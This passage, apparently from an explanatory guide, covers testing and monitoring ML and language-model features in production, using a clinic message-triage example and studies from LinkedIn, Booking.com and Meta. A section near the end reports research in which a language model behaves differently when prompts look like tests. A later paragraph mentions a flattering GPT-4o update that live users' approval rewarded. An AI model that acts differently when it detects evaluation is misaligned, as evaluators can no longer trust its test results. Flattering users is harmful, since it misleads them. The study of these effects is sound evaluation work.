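A team also has to decide what happens when a data test fails. One practitioner whom Shome and colleagues interviewed has the whole program stop, so that no wrong figures reach a business report. The clinic can't do that, because patients would have to wait, so it should send the affected messages straight to a nurse. Data tests of this kind wouldn't stop the message about the glucose meter, because the message has text, a plausible age and a common language.

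### From shadow runs to full release

A team can replay recent inputs through a new version before it handles live ones. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn does this for job and people searches. LinkedIn samples real queries, runs them on the candidate model and has a grader score the results. This revealed a 16% fall in one measure of result quality for company queries before any user saw the new version. It also cut the time to choose a candidate model from two weeks to three days.

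The next stages involve live traffic. Suppose a new version fails on one message in 10,000. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, the failure has a 95% chance of turning up at least once in about 30,000 messages. The time this takes depends on the traffic and on the share that the new version handles:

| Stage | Share of messages handled | Clinic with 500 messages a day | Service with a million uses a day |
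|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | 100%, with outputs hidden | 60 days | 43 minutes |
| Canary release | 5% | 1,200 days | 14 hours |
| A/B test | 50% | 120 days | 86 minutes |

Somebody still has to notice the failure, and a wrong "routine" label causes no crash.

A shadow run, like the silent trials in hospitals, reveals crashes, slow replies, unreadable outputs and every message for which the two versions give different outputs. It can't show how people respond to the new version, because users don't see its output. Shadow runs are therefore less informative for a chatbot, where each user message depends on the reply before it.

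A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users. It tests the whole product, including the alert to the nurse, and limits the harm if something breaks. It is good at revealing common and obvious faults but may miss those that appear only under full load or in a group of users outside the canary. At a small clinic, it would take years to reveal a rare fault.

An A/B test assigns users to the two versions at random and compares the outcomes. Randomisation makes it the best way to learn whether a change causes people to book more hotels or give up sooner, but it is a poor way to compare rare errors. Suppose the old model misses 10% of emergencies and the new one 6%, and one message in a hundred is urgent. An A/B test would need about 1,430 urgent messages for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, which would take the clinic more than nine months. In a shadow run, both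 models label the same messages, so about 300 urgent ones would be enough if the flips follow the pattern in the earlier example (3 lost and 15 gained). That would take two months, and the clinic would keep using the old model's labels throughout.

Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) make a similar point about online services in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*. They found that an A/B test can pick the worse of two algorithms more often than an offline evaluation does, because offline methods compare both algorithms on the same data.

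Some live tests also run both versions on the same data. For search results, a team can use interleaving, which mixes both versions' results into one list and counts how many of each version's results people choose. Amazon researchers used it to compare 114 pairs of ranking models over billions of queries, as they report in *How well do offline metrics predict online performance of product ranking models*. Booking.com, the travel site, restricts its A/B tests to cases where the two models disagree, according to a summary of Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*.

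At any stage, a team may need to roll back to the old version. To do so, it must keep the old model, prompt and harness working together, and decide beforehand which results will trigger a rollback. A rollback only changes how later messages are handled. Some patients whose messages the faulty version marked "routine" may still be waiting, so the clinic would also have to run the old model on all of those messages.

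### When offline scores and live results disagree

Bernardi and colleagues drew on about 150 models at Booking.com. For 23 of them, they compared the improvement in offline score with the change in conversion, the share of visitors who book. The correlation was −0.1, according to Data Science Central's *Surprise*, so a better score was almost no help in predicting whether more people would book. With only 23 models, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3. Booking.com was also a mature business, where the easy gains may already have been made.

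One of the company's recommenders shows how a score can mislead. It learned to suggest hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Visitors clicked on them, presumably to compare, but fewer booked because they had so many near-identical choices. Speed can also matter more than accuracy. In another experiment, making pages about 30% slower reduced conversion by about 0.5%.

A newer study of a chatbot at Meta, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), suggests that offline scores can predict live results if a team calibrates them against past experiments. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from a reply whether the user would come back within six hours, and used it to score each new version of the chatbot on the same 4,832 conversations. They then used a formula fitted to earlier experiments to predict from these scores how a week-long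 A/B test would change users' engagement.

They froze the formula and later checked it on 113 comparisons from eight new A/B tests. The raw classifier score gave 72 firm predictions, of which 24 were right and 31 were in the wrong direction, meaning that users engaged less with the version with the higher score. The calibrated score gave 75 predictions, of which 58 were right and none were in the wrong direction. For the other 17, the A/B test found no clear effect.

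Nearly all of this improvement came from including the difference in capability tier between the underlying models in the formula. All 31 reversed predictions concerned versions whose models belonged to different tiers. On the 78 comparisons within a tier, the two scores were right at nearly the same rate, with 25 of 42 predictions correct for the calibrated score and 23 of 40 for the raw score. So the raw score failed badly when the team moved to a stronger or weaker model. To correct for that, the team needed a record of past A/B tests, which a small clinic does not have.

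On a separate set of 157 comparisons, Meta's five other offline evaluators, a mix of graders and rule-based checks, had F1 scores from 0% to 47%, compared with 72% for the calibrated score. They may still have measured quality well, since a better answer doesn't always bring people back sooner.

Offline and live tests can also disagree when neither has made an error. Hannah Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example in which people ask two models to draft emails. Both models produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but model B's drafts are more often excellent. For difficult requests, B succeeds 70% of the time and A only 30%. People who get an excellent first draft trust the model with something difficult next, and people who get a merely usable one send another routine request:

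| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on first request | 90% | 90% |
| Second requests that are difficult | 10 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Success on second request | 83% | 72% |
| Average of the two | 87% | 81% |

Model B is at least as good as Model A on both easy and difficult requests, yet it loses the A/B test because people give it harder work. A fixed test set would rank B first. Hannah Li proves that the two methods must give the same ranking if the difference between the models on shared prompts is large enough compared with the shift in what people ask and with how much the new model's performance varies between tasks. The example is artificial, but teams should still report live results separately for easy and difficult requests, which takes little work.

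At LinkedIn, quality scores and live results did improve together. In two A/B tests, new versions that reduced poor matches by 29% and 51% also raised daily users by 0.12% and 0.13%. Across these companies, the agreement between offline scores and live results seems to depend on how closely the score matches what users came for, so a team has to measure that agreement for its own product.

### Monitoring the clinic's inbox

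Once a version is fully live, the clinic needs to notice if it gets worse. The clinic can start by tracking input statistics, such as the number of messages, their length, their languages and the share with missing fields. It should compare each day with the same weekday in recent weeks, because Monday's inbox differs from Saturday's.

The next signal is the output rate. Some practitioners in Shome and colleagues' study set alerts on it, and one company's alert goes off when its model automatically approves fewer insurance claims. For classifiers that give a score, Booking.com also looks at the shape of the score distribution. Two clear peaks suggest that the model separates the two classes well, and other shapes have helped the company find defects very early.

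Suppose the clinic's feature normally labels ten messages a day "urgent", and five of those are real emergencies. If a parsing fault stops all alerts, the count falls to zero. That would happen by chance only about once in 22,000 days, so the clinic can act on it the same evening. A partial failure is much harder to see. Suppose the model begins to miss half of the real emergencies, so that the daily count falls from 10 to 7.5. Single days vary by more than that, so the clinic has to add up four weeks:

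```
expected urgent labels in 28 days  = 28 × 10 = 280
typical variation by chance        = √280 ≈ 17
alert if the total is below          280 − 3 × 17 ≈ 230
expected total after the failure   = 28 × 7.5 = 210
```

The alert would probably go off, but by then the feature would have missed about 70 emergencies.

A stricter threshold would detect changes sooner but raise more false alarms. If the clinic watches 40 independent statistics and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, it will get about 12 false alarms a month. The limits above, set at three times the typical variation, would produce about three. Staff can investigate three alarms a month properly, but they would soon start to ignore the system if it raised 12.

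Labels give better evidence, but they arrive late and incomplete. Booking.com can't check a prediction about whether a guest will leave a review until after the trip. At the clinic, a nurse reads each "urgent" message at once, so the clinic learns of false alarms the same day. It may learn of a missed emergency only when the patient writes again or goes to a hospital, and it will never learn of some. The feature's label can also influence the label the nurse gives. One practitioner in Shome and colleagues' study deals with a similar problem by marking the traffic that no model has influenced and retraining only on that.

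Random human review fills much of this gap. Suppose a nurse reads 20 randomly chosen "routine" messages a day, which takes about ten minutes. In the partial failure above, about one routine message in 200 is really an emergency. The nurse would find the first one after about ten days on average, well before the four-week count raised an alarm. If the nurse instead read every routine message by the end of each day, the clinic would find the failure on the first day, but the reading would take about four hours a day.

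Reviewers at large services can't read everything, so an automated grader screens the traffic first. LinkedIn trained a small model to imitate a grader that costs about 90 times as much. On job searches, the small model's agreement with human experts (kappa) was 0.72, compared with 0.78 between the experts. LinkedIn can use it to score over 100 million pairs of queries and results a week.

During one incident, the rate of poor matches in the top ten results rose by 40% in a week. The closest measure of user behaviour, the ratio of jobs people dismissed to jobs they applied for, hardly moved, so someone watching only that ratio would have missed the problem. The grader's scores can also change when the company revises the grading policy, even if the search results stay the same, so Le and colleagues keep numbered versions of the policy.

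More fundamentally, input statistics describe only what patients write, so they can't show whether the labels are correct. If a drug turns out to have a dangerous side effect, messages that mention mild dizziness may suddenly become urgent without any change in their wording or number. Conversely, a school holiday may change the patients' ages and the length of their messages without making the labels less accurate.

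### Turning a live failure into a regression test

When a nurse finds the message about the glucose meter among the routine ones, the clinic should keep it as a permanent test. The clinic should save the exact message, the prompt, the model version, the settings and anything the harness looked up, because it may be unable to reproduce the failure without them. One practitioner told Shome and colleagues that records linking each prediction to its inputs had let their team investigate odd outputs long afterwards.

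The clinic then removes the patient's details and checks that the edited message still fails. Clinicians agree on the right label, and a developer adds variants of the message, setting some aside as fresh examples for the final check. From then on, the clinic runs them all several times whenever the model, prompt or harness changes.

Such a suite is valuable, but it grows one incident at a time. Chen and colleagues describe the same pattern in data tests, which engineers typically extend only after bad data has caused trouble in a live system. Suppose there are 200 kinds of failure and each occurs once in 100,000 messages. After 50,000 messages, or 100 days at the clinic, about 39% of the kinds will have occurred. Even if the clinic fixes each of these perfectly the first time, the other 61% will remain, and the regression suite will have no tests for them.

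Every test in the suite could pass at that point. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, offline tests catch known kinds of failure and live monitoring finds new ones. The same checks can often serve both purposes. For instance, the clinic can check before release that a quoted reason appears in the message, then run the same check on every live message.

### Models that behave differently in tests

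Some language models change their behaviour when a prompt resembles a test. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, the same tasks in exam-like and everyday wording. With the exam-like wording, the model wrote hundreds to more than a thousand extra characters of reasoning and more often ignored a request to give only the answer. Its accuracy improved little or inconsistently. In code repair, its formatting improved but its fixes did not. This evidence is narrow because it comes from one model, and some exam-like prompts asked the model to show its work, so the longer reasoning doesn't prove that it recognised a test. Still, a team that scores only exam-like prompts may measure behaviour that its users never see. Sampling real use avoids this because the model receives the exact prompts that the product sends.

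### Objections to testing on live users

People in a live test bear the risk of a bad version, often without knowing it. This is a strong objection to an A/B test of the clinic's labels, especially since a shadow run can answer the same question with fewer urgent messages and without changing anyone's care. The objection is weaker for a feature such as drafted replies, because the clinic can't learn how patients react without sending some. During that trial, a staff member can approve every draft before it is sent. Releasing the new version to everyone at once would expose more people to the same risk, so refusing to run a staged test protects patients only if the clinic also refuses the update.

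Approval from live users can also reward the wrong behaviour, as it did in the A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update. Hannah Li points out that a model can also raise its success rate by steering people towards easier requests, without getting better at any of them. And a real improvement may not show up at first if people learned from the old model not to ask certain things. These are good reasons not to let a single rating decide a release. For drafted replies, the clinic could count how often a patient has to write again about the same problem, and have a nurse score a random sample without seeing the patients' ratings.

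Privacy rules limit these checks. One practitioner in Shome and colleagues' study handles client data so sensitive that the team stores none of it and relies on weaker signals such as user feedback, which comes only from people who notice a problem and report it. Such a team can still count labels, errors and missing fields as messages pass through, and keep only the totals. It can also run a grader inside the same protected system and save only the scores. But totals and scores don't show why a failure happened, so the clinic would still need permission for a few authorised staff to read a small random sample of messages.
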